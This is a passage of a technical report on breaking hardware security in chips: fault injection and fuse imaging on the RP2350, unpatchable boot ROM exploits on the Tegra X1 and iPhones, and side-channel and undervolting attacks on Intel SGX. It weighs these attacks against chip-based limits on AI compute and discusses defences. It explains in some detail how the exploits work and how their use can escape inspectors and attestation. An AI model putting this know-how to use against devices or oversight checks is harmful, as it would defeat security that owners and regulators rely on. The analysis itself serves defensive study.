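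| Attacker | Method | Result | Fixed in the revised chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Cut power to the fuse memory while the chip read its settings | Debugging switched back on | Yes |
| Marius Muench | Voltage glitch during a restart | Unsigned code ran | Yes |
| Kévin Courdesses | One laser pulse during the signature check | Unsigned firmware ran | Yes |
| Hextree | Two pulses from a magnetic coil | Locked fuses became readable | Yes |
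| IOActive | Imaging with an ion beam | Fuse bits read in pairs | No |

The chip had glitch detectors, and its boot ROM used random delays and repeated checks. The slides for *Security through Transparency*, by Muench, Cullen and colleagues, explain that Muench got past the detectors partly because their designers had calibrated them for the chip's normal clock, while the code under attack ran on a slower one. Lasers and magnetic coils avoid the detectors by disturbing only a small area. IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures* notes that the chip has only four detectors, so a focused laser should be able to miss them all.

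Courdesses built his own laser platform, which he describes in *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget* (courk, 2025). Hackaday's *All the Attacks on the RP2350* (2025) traces the platform to a publicly available design for a 3D-printed microscope stage. During secure boot, the boot ROM copies the firmware into memory and then hashes it to check the signature. Courdesses supplied an altered program alongside a genuine signed one. After the boot ROM had copied the altered program, a laser pulse made the ROM hash the genuine one instead. The signature check passed, and the chip ran the altered program.

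Raspberry Pi afterwards lowered its estimates of how well its glitch detectors worked, how hard it is to inject several faults reliably, and how much a laser attack costs. These admissions are useful because the designers of other chips rarely publish what they expected before an attack.

### Reading fuses under a microscope

IOActive, a security company, attacked the fuses without running the chip. How easily a microscope can read a fuse depends on the type of fuse. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, explain that fuses cut by a laser are visible under an ordinary optical microscope. To read fuses that work by melting metal, an attacker usually has to remove the layers above them and use an electron microscope.

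The RP2350's fuse memory uses antifuses, which start out insulating. Its supplier had advertised the memory's contents as "virtually impossible to detect". Writing a 1 makes a permanent conducting path through an insulating layer that may be only about a nanometre thick, too thin for an ordinary electron microscope to show the damage. A more powerful type of electron microscope could show it, but one laboratory quoted just over $3,000 per sample, and a sample covers one bit or at best a few neighbours. The researchers estimated that reading a 256-bit key this way would cost more than half a million dollars. Touching each bit with microscopic probes and measuring its resistance also works, but is too slow for reading a whole memory.

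IOActive found a faster way to read the fuses by looking for the electrical effect of the damage. Its researchers removed the layers above the fuses and scanned the area with a weak beam of positively charged ions. The beam also charged the wires that select each row, which partly switched on the transistors there. The contact looked bright where a bit was 1, because the charge from the beam drained away through the conducting path, and dark where it was 0, because the charge could not drain. This method, called passive voltage contrast, is a standard way of finding defects in chips. After preparing the sample, the researchers could read 2,048 pairs of bits in about an hour.

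Each contact serves two bits, $a$ and $b$, and looks bright if either is 1. The image therefore gives only

$$r = a \lor b$$

If the neighbouring bits are blank, $b$ is always 0 and the image reveals the whole key. If they hold random data, a quarter of the contacts are dark on average, which shows that both bits are 0. The other contacts are bright, which leaves an average of 96 bits of a 128-bit key uncertain. That is too many to guess unless the error-correcting bits or other clues help. Raspberry Pi describes the extraction as "(almost) demonstrated" for this reason. A simple defence is to store the opposite of each key bit beside it, so that every contact looks bright. The researchers expect that attackers will eventually find a way to read the two bits separately.

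### The revised chip and a quarter-million-dollar bench

Raspberry Pi released a revised version, the A4, in the summer of 2025. According to the company's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, the A4 fixes the four fault attacks through changes to only the wiring layers, which also contain the boot ROM. The company withdrew unsold stock of the old version and opened a second $20,000 challenge, this time for extracting a key through side channels in the chip's encryption code. Nobody had won when Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* extended the deadline again, to 31 October 2026.

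In September 2026 Ledger Donjon, the security team of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, broke the A4 with a laser. *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes the attack. The team had set up the chip according to the rules of the first challenge, with the glitch detectors at their highest sensitivity and debugging permanently disabled.

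The chip stores the setting that disables debugging in eight fuse rows and takes a vote among them, so a fault in one row would not change the result. But trusted software can override the setting through a register in which each permission is a single bit. Ledger Donjon located the register by the light its transistors gave off and hit it with laser pulses at two nearby positions. Changing one bit reconnected the debugger and changing the other gave it access to protected memory, which bypassed the fuses without altering them.

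Another lock, which the chip's firmware applied at every start, protected the secret itself. The team used a special reset to stop the chip before the firmware ran, then read the secret with the debugger. August (2026), in *Laser Your Way Into Debug Mode On The RP2350*, finds it "kind of impressive" that such a simple microcontroller took this much effort.

Fixing known attacks had also failed to stop laser attacks on an earlier chip family, Microchip's ATECC, which is used to protect keys in cryptocurrency wallets. A single laser fault broke it in 2020, and a double fault broke a revised version in 2021. Hériveaux (2022), in *Triple Exploit Chain with Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Element*, then presented three more weaknesses in the next version. Microchip had changed only the ROM each time and left the light-vulnerable memory the same.

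### What the cheap and expensive versions cost

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts homemade laser systems like Courdesses's at under €1,000, and *Fraktal Unveils a Low-Cost Open Source Raspberry Pi Pico-Powered Laser Fault Injection Rig* reports that the company Fraktal has since published plans for one costing less than €500. Ledger Donjon's bench cost about $250,000. The two attacks needed different information, which may explain much of the difference in cost. Courdesses could study the boot ROM's code, which Raspberry Pi had published, and needed to disturb one instruction. Ledger Donjon had to find two particular bits in the silicon. A cheap laser might well be enough to repeat Ledger Donjon's attack now that others know which register to look for.

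The skill needed is harder to estimate. Ledger Donjon also used a single laser pulse to set a new password on a payment-style card for storing cryptocurrency, made by its competitor Tangem, whose chip had a high security certification (EAL6+). Ledger Donjon's *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack* says this took "extensive initial effort" as well as the expensive bench. After an earlier attack on an ATECC chip used in one of its wallets, Coinkite guessed in *Laser Fault Injection* that the attack had taken several person-years of work. Coinkite had an interest in making the attack look difficult, so this is probably closer to an upper estimate.

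Most chip losses seem to happen while the attacker is searching for working laser settings. Tangem's *Laser Fault Injection (LFI) Attacks Against Secure Elements* says Ledger Donjon reported significant losses at this stage on the ATECC chips. An attacker can use spare chips for the search, but if only one chip holds the secret, the final attempt on that chip has to work.

Imaging destroys every chip it reads. The ion-beam machine costs several hundred thousand dollars, but Keysight puts the rental price with an operator at $400 to $600 an hour, or $4,000 to $6,000 for ten hours. In *RP2350 Hacking Challenge*, Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) estimate one to two weeks of preparation on practice chips, then one to two days for each target. They expect a small risk of damaging the chip before reading it. One polishing method they tried early on turned every fuse in the memory to 1.

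### Attacks on one chip and secrets shared by many

Flipping a register bit with a laser unlocks one chip, and the change is lost when the power goes off. A small implant could repeat the voltage glitches used on the RP2350 at every start, as with the Tegra X2, and Keysight says such modification chips usually cost under $100. A laser attack would require opening the package and aligning the laser precisely on every machine, so it is a poor way to keep thousands of chips unlocked.

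At one chip a day, a single laser bench would need 27 years to break 10,000 chips, the number in Petrie's scenario. Twenty-eight benches would finish in about a year and cost $7 million at Ledger Donjon's price, which a billion-dollar project could afford. But unless the fault let the attacker make a permanent change, the attacker would have to repeat the laser attack on all 10,000 chips after a power cut.

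If a manufacturer encrypts the firmware of a whole product line with the same key, an attacker who destroys one chip to read the key can decrypt the firmware of every chip in the line. Zonenberg and colleagues therefore advise giving each chip its own key, or using public-key cryptography so that the chip doesn't need to hold a valuable secret.

Imaging is still useful to an attacker when each chip has its own key. An attestation key read from a destroyed chip lets the attacker forge statements from that chip, but they have to destroy one chip for each one they want to impersonate.

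A laser fault can also break secure boot without exposing the keys. In *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element*, Ledger Donjon reports that it used a laser to run unapproved firmware on TROPIC01, a security chip with a public design, but that the chip's separate hardware storage still protected its secrets. Such storage would protect an attestation key, but it would not help a chip whose only task is to enforce a limit through its firmware.

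### AMD's protection for the back of the chip

On 12 November 2026 AMD announced processors designed to resist attacks through the back of the chip. According to the press release, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, the Versal tamper-resistant devices have a second piece of silicon bonded over the entire back of the main one. Sensors in this layer are meant to detect physical attacks, and the device is meant not to start if someone has tampered with the layer or removed it. AMD also says an added glitch detector can detect glitches on two power supplies at once.

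AMD says that, among chips whose logic customers can reconfigure after manufacture, these devices are the first with built-in protection for the back of the silicon. It expects to supply samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028. Outside researchers have no devices yet, so they cannot test the protection.

The design addresses the route that Courdesses and Ledger Donjon used. An attacker would have to get light through the protective layer or remove it and then defeat the check that stops the device from starting. That check would be an obvious target for another fault. Refusing to start also doesn't by itself protect against imaging, because IOActive's method works on a chip that will never run again and reached the RP2350's fuses from the front.

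### What an inspector would see

These attacks leave much clearer marks than voltage glitching. Courdesses ground away part of the package to expose the silicon. Ledger Donjon removed the metal frame behind the chip, which cut the chip's electrical ground connection, and restored it with a copper wire. According to Coinkite, the earlier ATECC attack involved destroying the case, removing the chip from its board and plastic package, and grinding the silicon thinner. An inspector who could look at the chip would be very unlikely to miss such damage, but a photograph of the outside of the server would not show it.

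The chip's own records are less helpful. The RP2350 records when a glitch detector caused its last reset, but a laser pulse that doesn't trigger a detector isn't recorded. The physical marks are also only on the chips the attacker opened. If one of those chips contained a shared key, the attacker could throw that chip away and use the key against thousands of others with intact packages.

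## Boot ROM flaws that cannot be patched

A flaw in a boot ROM can do as much damage as a stolen shared key, and an attacker can exploit it without destroying a chip. An exploit that works on one chip works on every chip of the same version, often with only a cable and a computer. The manufacturer can usually correct the code only in chips it has not yet made.

Nvidia's Tegra X1, the chip in the original Nintendo Switch, has a well-documented boot ROM flaw. Two exploits for it became public in April 2018. Temkin (2018) called the first one Fusée Gelée in *Vulnerability Disclosure*. fail0verflow, a group of console hackers, developed the second independently and described it in *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*.

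### The Tegra X1's recovery mode

The Tegra's boot ROM has a recovery mode, in which it accepts a small program over USB instead of reading one from storage, so that factories can load the first software onto a new device and repairers can revive one whose storage is corrupted. This mode remains available in finished consoles. The boot ROM checks a signature on every recovery command to stop owners from loading whatever they like.

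However, it reads the whole command and the accompanying program into memory before checking the signature. An attacker can therefore fill a large area of memory with unsigned code, though that code is harmless unless something makes the processor jump to it.

A mistake in another part of the USB code makes the jump possible. During a transfer, the boot ROM still answers routine queries from the computer at the other end of the cable, such as a request for the device's status. Each query includes a 16-bit number that gives the most data the computer will accept, up to 65,535 bytes. The device should send the smaller of the amount requested and the amount it has:

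$$n_{\text{sent}} = \min(n_{\text{requested}},\ n_{\text{available}})$$

A status answer is two bytes long, but for three kinds of query the code sets $n_{\text{available}}$ equal to $n_{\text{requested}}$, so taking the minimum of the two no longer limits how many bytes are copied. If the computer requests 65,535 bytes, the boot ROM copies the two status bytes and the next 65,533 bytes of memory into a much shorter outgoing buffer.

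The status bytes are on the stack, where the processor keeps temporary values and return addresses, which tell it where to continue when a function ends. The attacker's unsigned data start immediately after the stack, so they make up most of what the boot ROM copies. The outgoing buffer is a little before the stack in memory, so the copy runs past the end of the buffer and over the whole stack, replacing the return addresses with values the attacker chose. When the current function ends, the processor jumps to the attacker's code before the boot ROM reaches the signature check.

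Ordinary computers have long had defences against this kind of attack. They can put a marker, called a canary, on the stack to reveal overwriting, stop the processor from running data as code, and load programs at random addresses. Temkin found none of these defences in the Tegra's boot ROM, and speculated that Nvidia had left out the canary to save space and keep the code simple.

### Control before the lock-outs

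The exploit is especially damaging because it takes control before the boot ROM applies its lock-outs. These normally make the keys in the fuses unreadable and hide the boot ROM's own code before the next program starts. The attacker's program can therefore read the keys, copy the boot ROM and start any software on the main processor with the highest privileges. It can also replace or remove every later check in secure boot.

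One of the lock-outs had helped to hide the flaw by keeping the boot ROM code secret. Researchers defeated this lock-out on a Tegra X1 with the voltage glitching described earlier and read the code. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, cites the talk *Glitching the Switch* for how researchers then found the USB flaw.

### Disclosure and 17.79 million consoles

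fail0verflow reported the flaw to Google, because many Android devices use Tegra chips, and planned to publish after 90 days, on 25 April 2018. Temkin reported it to Nvidia and agreed to wait until 15 June unless another group published first. Temkin also warned that Team Xecuter, a group that sold console modification chips, seemed to have the same exploit or an equivalent one and was planning to sell it.

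Both exploits came out earlier than planned, soon after someone published the flaw two days before fail0verflow's deadline. In an email quoted in The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one*, Temkin argued that once anyone has shared an unpatchable exploit, even in an underground forum, malicious people can build on it, so the public is better off knowing the details. Nvidia declined to comment.

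*Lifetime Switch sales have surpassed 17M units* (Kerr, 2018) reported on 26 April that Nintendo had sold 17.79 million Switches since the launch in March 2017. According to Temkin and fail0verflow, every Switch then in existence had the flaw.

Nintendo could not fix them with a software update, because an update changes the programs in the console's storage, and the boot ROM loads none of these in recovery mode. The Tegra could correct its boot ROM with small patches stored in fuses, which the chip applies as it starts. But when the manufacturer burned the fuse that marks a chip as ready for sale, it also blocked access to the patch fuses. This lock prevents owners from using patches to change the code on which all later checks rely, but it also kept Nintendo from repairing the consoles. Temkin's report offered no solution for those already sold.

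For new consoles, the report recommended a factory patch to limit the length of the answers, or a move to a revised chip, the T214. Nintendo did both. In mid-2018 it began selling Switches with the old chip and a patch in the chip's fuses, and in 2019 it used the T214 in a revised Switch and the smaller Switch Lite.

These fixes stopped the USB exploit but not voltage glitching. In 2020 Team Xecuter began selling modification chips for the newer consoles. The chip is soldered inside the console and disturbs the processor's supply voltage during secure boot every time the console starts, so that it accepts an unsigned program. American prosecutors charged three of the group's members that October, but copies of the chips continued to appear. By 2023 hobbyists had released free software that turned a microcontroller board costing a few dollars into a similar device.

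The factory fix therefore held for about two years. It also made each break harder and more expensive. The owner of an early Switch needs only a cable and a short piece of wire to put the console into recovery mode. The owner of a later one has to open the case, buy a part and solder it to very small contacts, or pay somebody to do so, and an inspector can find that part.

### Apple's boot ROMs

Apple has had the same problem several times, beginning with early iPhones. In September 2019 a developer known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for Apple's A5 to A11 chips, used in iPhones from the 4S to the X. Like Fusée Gelée, it attacks a recovery mode over USB. If a transfer stops partway, the boot ROM releases the memory it was using as a buffer but keeps the buffer's address. In the next session it writes to that address, although the memory may now hold something else.

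axi0mX found the flaw after Apple had corrected it in 2018 in the bootloader, which shares USB code with the boot ROM. Apple could update the bootloader but not the boot ROM, so the update protected one copy of the code and drew attention to the other. A manufacturer that uses the same code in both places has this difficulty with every such mistake it finds.

Gadget Hacks' *Unpatchable iPhone Exploit A12 A13 Chips* describes usbliter8 as the first public exploit of this kind for the A12 and A13. The security company Paradigm Shift released it on 18 June 2026. As Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) explains, the underlying bug is in the USB controller, a circuit that Apple uses but Synopsys designed. The controller writes incoming request packets directly into memory and moves a pointer forward by the size of each one. The buffer has room for three packets of 8 bytes. When a fourth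 arrives, the controller moves the pointer back by 24 bytes and starts again. But it also accepts shorter packets, which can take up only 4 bytes. If each packet takes up $s$ bytes, the pointer's net movement per round is

$$\Delta = 3s - 24$$

which is zero for normal packets and −12 for the shortest ones. By sending many short packets, an attacker can move the pointer backwards out of the buffer and make the controller overwrite other data.

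The bug has no effect on the older A11, because its driver resets the pointer after each packet. The A14 and later chips seem to be safe because they have a circuit that limits which memory the USB controller can reach, and their boot ROMs appear to configure it correctly. The A12 and A13 also have this circuit, but their boot ROMs leave it in a mode that does not restrict access.

On the A12, the attacker can then overwrite a return address, much as on the Tegra. The A13 signs its return addresses cryptographically, and Paradigm Shift needed several steps to get around this. Signing made the exploit harder to write, but people who use the published code don't have to repeat that work.

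On iPhones from the 5s onwards, neither exploit gives an attacker everything on the phone, because both take over only the main processor, and the keys that protect the owner's data depend on a separate security processor with its own boot ROM. The oldest phones that checkm8 affects lack this security processor, and the Tegra X1's keys were not separated in this way from the flawed code.

| Chip | First on sale | Public break | Time between |
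|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Tegra X1 | May 2015 | April 2018 | 2 years 11 months |
| Apple A5, the oldest chip checkm8 affects | March 2011 | September 2019 | 8 years 6 months |
| Apple A11, the newest chip checkm8 affects | September 2017 | September 2019 | 2 years |
| Apple A12 | September 2018 | June 2026 | 7 years 9 months |
| Apple A13 | September 2019 | June 2026 | 6 years 9 months |

Petrie's calculations for AI chips assume five years of use, and two of these five chips were broken sooner than that. The table doesn't show how likely a new chip is to be broken in that time, because it leaves out chips that nobody has publicly broken. It may also overstate how long the listed chips were secure, since someone could have found a flaw earlier without disclosing it. fail0verflow called the Tegra flaw "so obvious that multiple people have independently discovered it", and a government that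 found such a flaw in an AI chip would have good reason to keep it secret.

The manufacturer's only complete remedy is to replace the hardware. Paradigm Shift recommends newer devices, and MITRE notes that owners may have to take vulnerable ones out of service. This remedy relies on owners wanting their devices to be secure, and a company that had just escaped a limit on its AI chips would not send them back.

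### How far formal proof would help

Manufacturers could try to avoid mistakes in boot ROMs through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property for every possible input. Boot ROMs are good candidates because they are short (the Xbox One's was about 19 kilobytes) and nobody can correct them later, which makes a large effort before manufacture easier to justify than for most software.

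The effort needed is also falling. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such proofs used to take years of expert work, which ruled them out for most projects. Anthropic and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs. For each program $P$, the proof covers every input $x$ smaller than 64 megabytes:

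$$\forall x,\ |x| < 64\ \text{MB}: \quad P(x) \text{ exits normally}$$

Exiting normally here means exiting without a crash, a failed internal check or a memory-safety error, such as writing past the end of a buffer. Rocq, a separate proof-checking program, verified each proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

A proof of this kind would very probably have caught the Tegra X1's flaw, because the oversized copy is a memory-safety error, but so would a much simpler test. Temkin points out that anyone can check for the flaw by sending one oversized request and seeing whether the device returns more than two bytes. Lowering the cost of proofs doesn't help if a manufacturer skips even basic tests.

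usbliter8 would have been harder to rule out. A proof about software starts from a model of the hardware, and a natural model would have the USB controller write only inside its buffer. Apple's code could have satisfied such a proof while the real controller wrote elsewhere. The libraries in Anthropic's project were easier in this respect, since the proofs treated each program as running alone, in a single thread, on a modelled RISC-V processor. A boot ROM shares its memory with circuits that write to it while it runs.

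The software underneath a proved program can fail too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a verified version of zlib, a common compression library, written in the language Lean. Feeding the program unusual inputs exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code every Lean program needs, which the proof did not cover. Proofs about compiled code, like Anthropic's, avoid part of this problem because they cover whatever the compiler built into the program.

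Some dangerous code contains no memory error. The testing loader in the Tegra X2's boot ROM, for example, worked as designed. Siemens made a different design mistake in its S7-1500 industrial controllers. MITRE cites research showing that the security chip in every S7-1500 holds the same secret material. An attacker with one controller can therefore use its chip to prepare altered firmware that the others will accept. To exclude such cases, the manufacturer would have to specify who may run code and which secrets devices may share, and then prove that the design follows those rules.

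Fault injection is the more basic limit, because a proof assumes that the processor carries out each instruction correctly. Nvidia has already run into this with the small control processors inside its graphics chips. Bristol, in *Proving Safety at Scale*, reports that each Nvidia chipset contains 10 to 40 of these processors and that the company had shipped more than a billion by 2024. Nvidia writes some of their firmware in SPARK, a programming language whose tools can prove that a program is free of run-time errors. When two of Nvidia's own security researchers, Matrosov and Zabrocki, attacked SPARK firmware, they ended up looking for a weakness outside the software. *Glitching RISC-V chips* (Matrosov and Zabrocki, 2021) describes the one they found, an ambiguity in the specification of the processor's instruction set about the register that holds the address the processor jumps to after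 an error. *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* (Moy, 2021) says that they then glitched an Nvidia chip to exploit it.

Moy and Bristol both work for AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, and Moy presents the episode as a success for the language because the attackers had to bypass the code. That is fair, but the firmware still did not protect the chip from a glitch. Attackers also used induced faults to break the Xbox One's security, although its boot ROM had no known software bug.

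A proof can account for faults if it assumes a fixed set of possible faults. For example, it might show that skipping any single instruction never causes the boot ROM to start an unsigned program. If the boot ROM executes 5,000 instructions before accepting or rejecting a program, there are 5,000 cases, or about 12.5 million if the attacker can skip two instructions. A computer could check that many. But a glitch can also put wrong values into registers, as one of the Xbox One glitches did, and the number of possible wrong values is far larger.

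If a boot ROM lacks defences against glitches, nobody can patch that flaw. NCC Group's *There's a Hole in Your SoC* describes a voltage-glitching attack on the boot ROM of the MT8163V, a MediaTek chip. NCC Group suspected that many other MediaTek chips in phones, tablets and home networking equipment were vulnerable because they boot in the same way, but had not tested them.

Formal proof is still worthwhile for a chip that enforces a limit on its owner. If it removes the software flaws, the owner has to attack each chip physically, as with the later Switches. For a company with 10,000 chips, that is much more work than running a published program 10,000 times. Formal proof is also worthwhile for Petrie's security blocks. They run no boot code, but a mistake in their circuit would be just as permanent and would be in every copy of the block on every chip.

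### What a seized device would show

The USB exploits leave very little evidence. ShofEL2 runs in the console's working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, so the owner has to run it again each time the console starts. It doesn't need to use the built-in storage, so fail0verflow described its use as "completely undetectable to existing software". An owner could run Linux from a removable card one day and Nintendo's own system the next. If the owner used the wire method to enter recovery mode, the case would also show no sign of having been opened.

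checkm8 has the same property, and companies that make forensic tools for the police have taken advantage of it. Their tools run from the phone's memory and copy its data without altering the storage, so a second examiner can repeat the extraction and get the same result. An owner who wanted to hide the use of an exploit would benefit in the same way.

Attestation might not reveal the exploit either, because the exploit takes over the stage that begins the running record of start-up code. The attacker could record the approved programs' hashes and then run different programs. If the lock-outs protect the attestation key, as they protected the Tegra X1's fuse keys, the attacker can also copy the key and sign false statements on another computer.

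Someone who alters the storage, forgets a removable card or automates the exploit does leave evidence. A data centre with thousands of chips would need something to rerun the exploit after every restart, perhaps a small device left in each server or a changed program on the computer that manages the servers. Inspectors who arrived while the chips were running might also find the altered software in memory. Switching the machines off to take them away would erase that software, but a modification chip like those in the later Switches would still be soldered to the board.

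## Side channels and undervolting against Intel SGX

Attacks on Intel's SGX can be distributed as software, like the boot ROM exploits for the Nintendo Switch and the iPhone, but Intel could usually fix the flaws in processors it had already sold. Intel designed SGX to protect an enclave from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. Researchers repeatedly defeated this protection, first through side channels and then by lowering the processor's voltage. Some extracted attestation keys, which damaged trust even in machines they had never touched.

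### What SGX promised

Intel released SGX in 2015. SGX isolates individual processes, whereas later designs from AMD and Intel protect whole virtual machines (Wilke 2025, *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*). The operating system still starts an SGX enclave, gives it memory and decides when it runs.

For attestation, SGX uses an enclave written by Intel, called the quoting enclave. It holds the attestation key and signs a hash of another enclave's code and starting data. The processor derives enclave keys from secrets in its fuses, and no enclave can read those secrets.

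The first version of SGX also protected data strongly once they left the processor. For each block of memory the processor kept a counter $c$, which increased with every write, and it stored a short tag beside the encrypted block $C$:

$$\text{tag} = \text{MAC}_k(a, c, C)$$

Here $a$ is the block's address and MAC is a function that nobody can compute without the secret key $k$. If an attacker restores an old copy of the block and its old tag, the tag no longer matches because the counter has changed. The counters were also in ordinary memory, so the processor protected them with further counters, arranged in a tree whose root never left the chip.

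This gave enclaves freshness, but it made large memories impractical. The first SGX processors reserved only 128 megabytes, shared by all enclaves. According to Wilke, this limit ruled out many industrial uses, and Intel's later version for servers gave up freshness and cryptographic protection against altered data to support more memory.

Intel never promised that SGX would stop leaks through timing. Its guidance left that problem to the programmers who wrote enclaves.

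### A secret byte and 256 memory lines

A processor keeps copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which it fills in 64-byte blocks called lines. Suppose reading a line takes 50 clock cycles from the cache and 250 from main memory.

Now suppose an enclave has a secret byte $s$, a number from 0 to 255, and uses it to look something up in a public table of 256 lines. If the table starts at address $B$, the enclave reads address

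$$A = B + 64s$$

The attacker can read the same table. Before the lookup, the attacker removes all 256 lines from the cache. The enclave's lookup brings one of them back. The attacker then reads every line and times each read. If line 83 takes 50 cycles and the other 255 take about 250, the secret byte is 83. With $t_i$ as the time for line $i$, the attacker's guess is

$$\hat{s} = \arg\min_i t_i$$

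The attacker has learned all eight bits of the secret without reading any of the enclave's memory. Other programs also use the cache, so real measurements contain errors, but repeating the measurement removes most of them. If one round is right 90% of the time, the majority answer from five independent rounds is right about 99% of the time.

An attacker can't directly time reads of a table inside the enclave, but they can fill the cache with their own data, let the enclave run, and check which of their cache lines it pushed out.

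Control of the operating system makes these measurements much easier. The operating system allocates memory in pages of 4,096 bytes, and an attacker who controls it can make a page temporarily unavailable to detect when the enclave tries to use that page. The table in the example would fill exactly four pages, so knowing which page the enclave used is enough to reveal two of the secret's eight bits. The attacker can also use single-stepping, which means setting a hardware timer to interrupt the enclave after every instruction, and inspect the cache each time. Most researchers have used such methods to extract cryptographic keys, but Wilke cites work showing that ordinary software, such as an image decoder, also leaks information about its data.

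A programmer can stop the leak in the example by having the enclave read all 256 lines every time and keep only the one it needs. Wilke considers this feasible for small programs and cryptographic libraries but infeasible for all the software in a virtual machine, and programmers often get it wrong even in the feasible cases. Intel has since given SGX a defence against single-stepping and built one into TDX, its newer technology for protecting virtual machines. Wilke found a flaw that stopped TDX's defence from switching on. Neither defence prevents the leak through memory pages.

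### Foreshadow

Foreshadow, published by Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues in August 2018, worked even against carefully programmed enclaves, because the attacker's own code did the memory lookup that revealed the secret. It exploits speculative execution, in which a processor saves time by carrying out instructions before determining whether they should run. If they should not have run, the processor discards their results, but any data they loaded into the cache stays there.

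When a program outside an enclave tries to read the enclave's memory, the processor normally returns a dummy value. Foreshadow avoids this by first having the operating system mark the page as absent from memory. The processor should then stop the read with an error, but affected Intel chips briefly pass the real data to the following instructions if the data are in the first-level cache, the one nearest the core. The attacker's next instruction uses the secret byte to choose which of 256 lines in the attacker's own memory to read. The processor then raises the error and discards the byte, but the attacker recovers it by timing reads of the 256 lines.

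The attack worked even when the enclave was not running. The operating system uses an SGX instruction to move an encrypted enclave page back into protected memory, and this instruction left the decrypted contents in the first-level cache. An attacker could therefore load any page of an enclave and read it byte by byte.

Van Bulck and colleagues used this to read keys from Intel's own enclaves, including the quoting enclave's attestation key. They confirmed the keys were genuine by forging attestations.

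### One key and everyone who relied on it

An attacker with a stolen attestation key could run an ordinary program on an ordinary computer, send a customer a forged attestation, and receive the secrets the customer would have given the real enclave. The customer might never have used the machine the key came from.

Intel's concern for privacy made the problem worse. It did not want websites to be able to track people by their processor's signature, so SGX originally used a group signature scheme called EPID (Enhanced Privacy ID). Each processor had its own private key, but one public key verified the signatures of a whole group:

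$$\text{Verify}(\text{pk}_{\text{group}},\, m,\, \sigma_i) = 1 \quad \text{for every member } i$$

The verifier learned that some member of the group had signed the message $m$, but not which one. If an attacker had stolen one key from a group of a million processors, a customer who received a signature could not tell whether it came from the attacker or from one of the 999,999 uncompromised processors. Rejecting every signature from the group would have excluded those processors too.

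EPID lets Intel revoke a single group member. If Intel obtains the stolen key, or a signature that it knows to be false, it can publish a list that lets verifiers reject further signatures made with that key. Intel gets neither if the attacker keeps the key secret and uses it sparingly. Intel later introduced a different system for data centres that gives each machine its own certificate. This makes it easier to identify and revoke one machine, but does not help anyone notice that a key has been stolen.

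### Renewing the keys

Intel mainly responded by fixing the flaw and replacing all the keys at once. For Foreshadow, it updated the processor's microcode, the low-level code that controls how the processor carries out some instructions. The update made the processor empty its first-level cache when it left an enclave. A second program on the same core could still observe that cache, so attestations also began to show whether the owner had turned off core sharing.

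The update could restore trust because SGX derives its keys from both a secret in the fuses and the microcode version. As in AMD's scheme for SEV-SNP, an attacker who steals one version's key cannot use it to derive the keys for later versions. After an update, a processor can prove to Intel that it has the new key and receive a fresh attestation key. Intel then tells customers that machines with older versions are out of date. Buhren and Krachenfels defeated AMD's scheme with a glitch that let them choose the version number, but Foreshadow did not let an attacker choose the version or learn the fuse secret.

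In June 2020 van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues published SGAxe, which used another leak to get around the repair. It extracted attestation keys from machines that had Intel's current updates and that Intel's attestation service still reported as trustworthy. When a processor removes a line from the first-level cache, the data pass through a small internal buffer, and speculative instructions could read what was left there. Intel had already changed its processors to overwrite such buffers at certain moments, but an attacker could force data out of the cache and into the buffer after the overwrite.

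SGAxe first read the sealing key that the quoting enclave used to encrypt data stored outside the enclave, then used it to decrypt the machine's attestation key. To demonstrate this, the researchers ran a Twitter bot that issued signed attestations on request. Intel again responded with new microcode and keys.

Such an update protects customers only once it reaches the machines and their own software starts rejecting the old version. SGX takes its version number from microcode loaded early in start-up, so most owners need new firmware from their motherboard's manufacturer. Intel releases the microcode to the manufacturer, which has to test it, include it in new firmware and persuade owners to install that firmware.

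*SGX.Fail* (2022), by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, examined how these delays affected two commercial products. One was Secret Network, a blockchain that used SGX to keep transactions private and stored the same master key in every machine's enclave. The researchers joined the network with a machine vulnerable to flaws that Intel had already disclosed, and extracted the master key, which could decrypt every private transaction since the network began. A later update could protect new transactions with a new key, but the old key would still decrypt earlier ones.

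The other product was PowerDVD, a program that used SGX to stop home computer owners from copying ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs. It is one of the few commercial uses of SGX against a machine's owner. PowerDVD's maker had to either accept machines with known flaws or refuse to play discs for paying customers whose motherboard makers had not supplied an update. The researchers concluded that neither product met its original security goals, probably because the update process was slow and partly manual. By then, Intel had dropped SGX from its newer home computer processors but kept it on servers.

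### From Plundervolt to VoltPillager

Side channels only let an attacker read data, but researchers soon found that software could also make an enclave compute wrong results. On many Intel processors, a program with administrator rights could lower the supply voltage. This is called undervolting, and owners used it to make laptops run cooler. If the voltage fell too far, signals inside the processor arrived late, as in voltage glitching, and some calculations came out wrong.

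Murdock, Oswald and colleagues announced the Plundervolt attack in December 2019. They lowered the processor's voltage while an enclave was running, enough to corrupt some multiplications and encryption steps but not enough to crash the machine. SGX's memory protection did not prevent this, because the errors occurred inside the processor, which then encrypted and stored the wrong results as usual.

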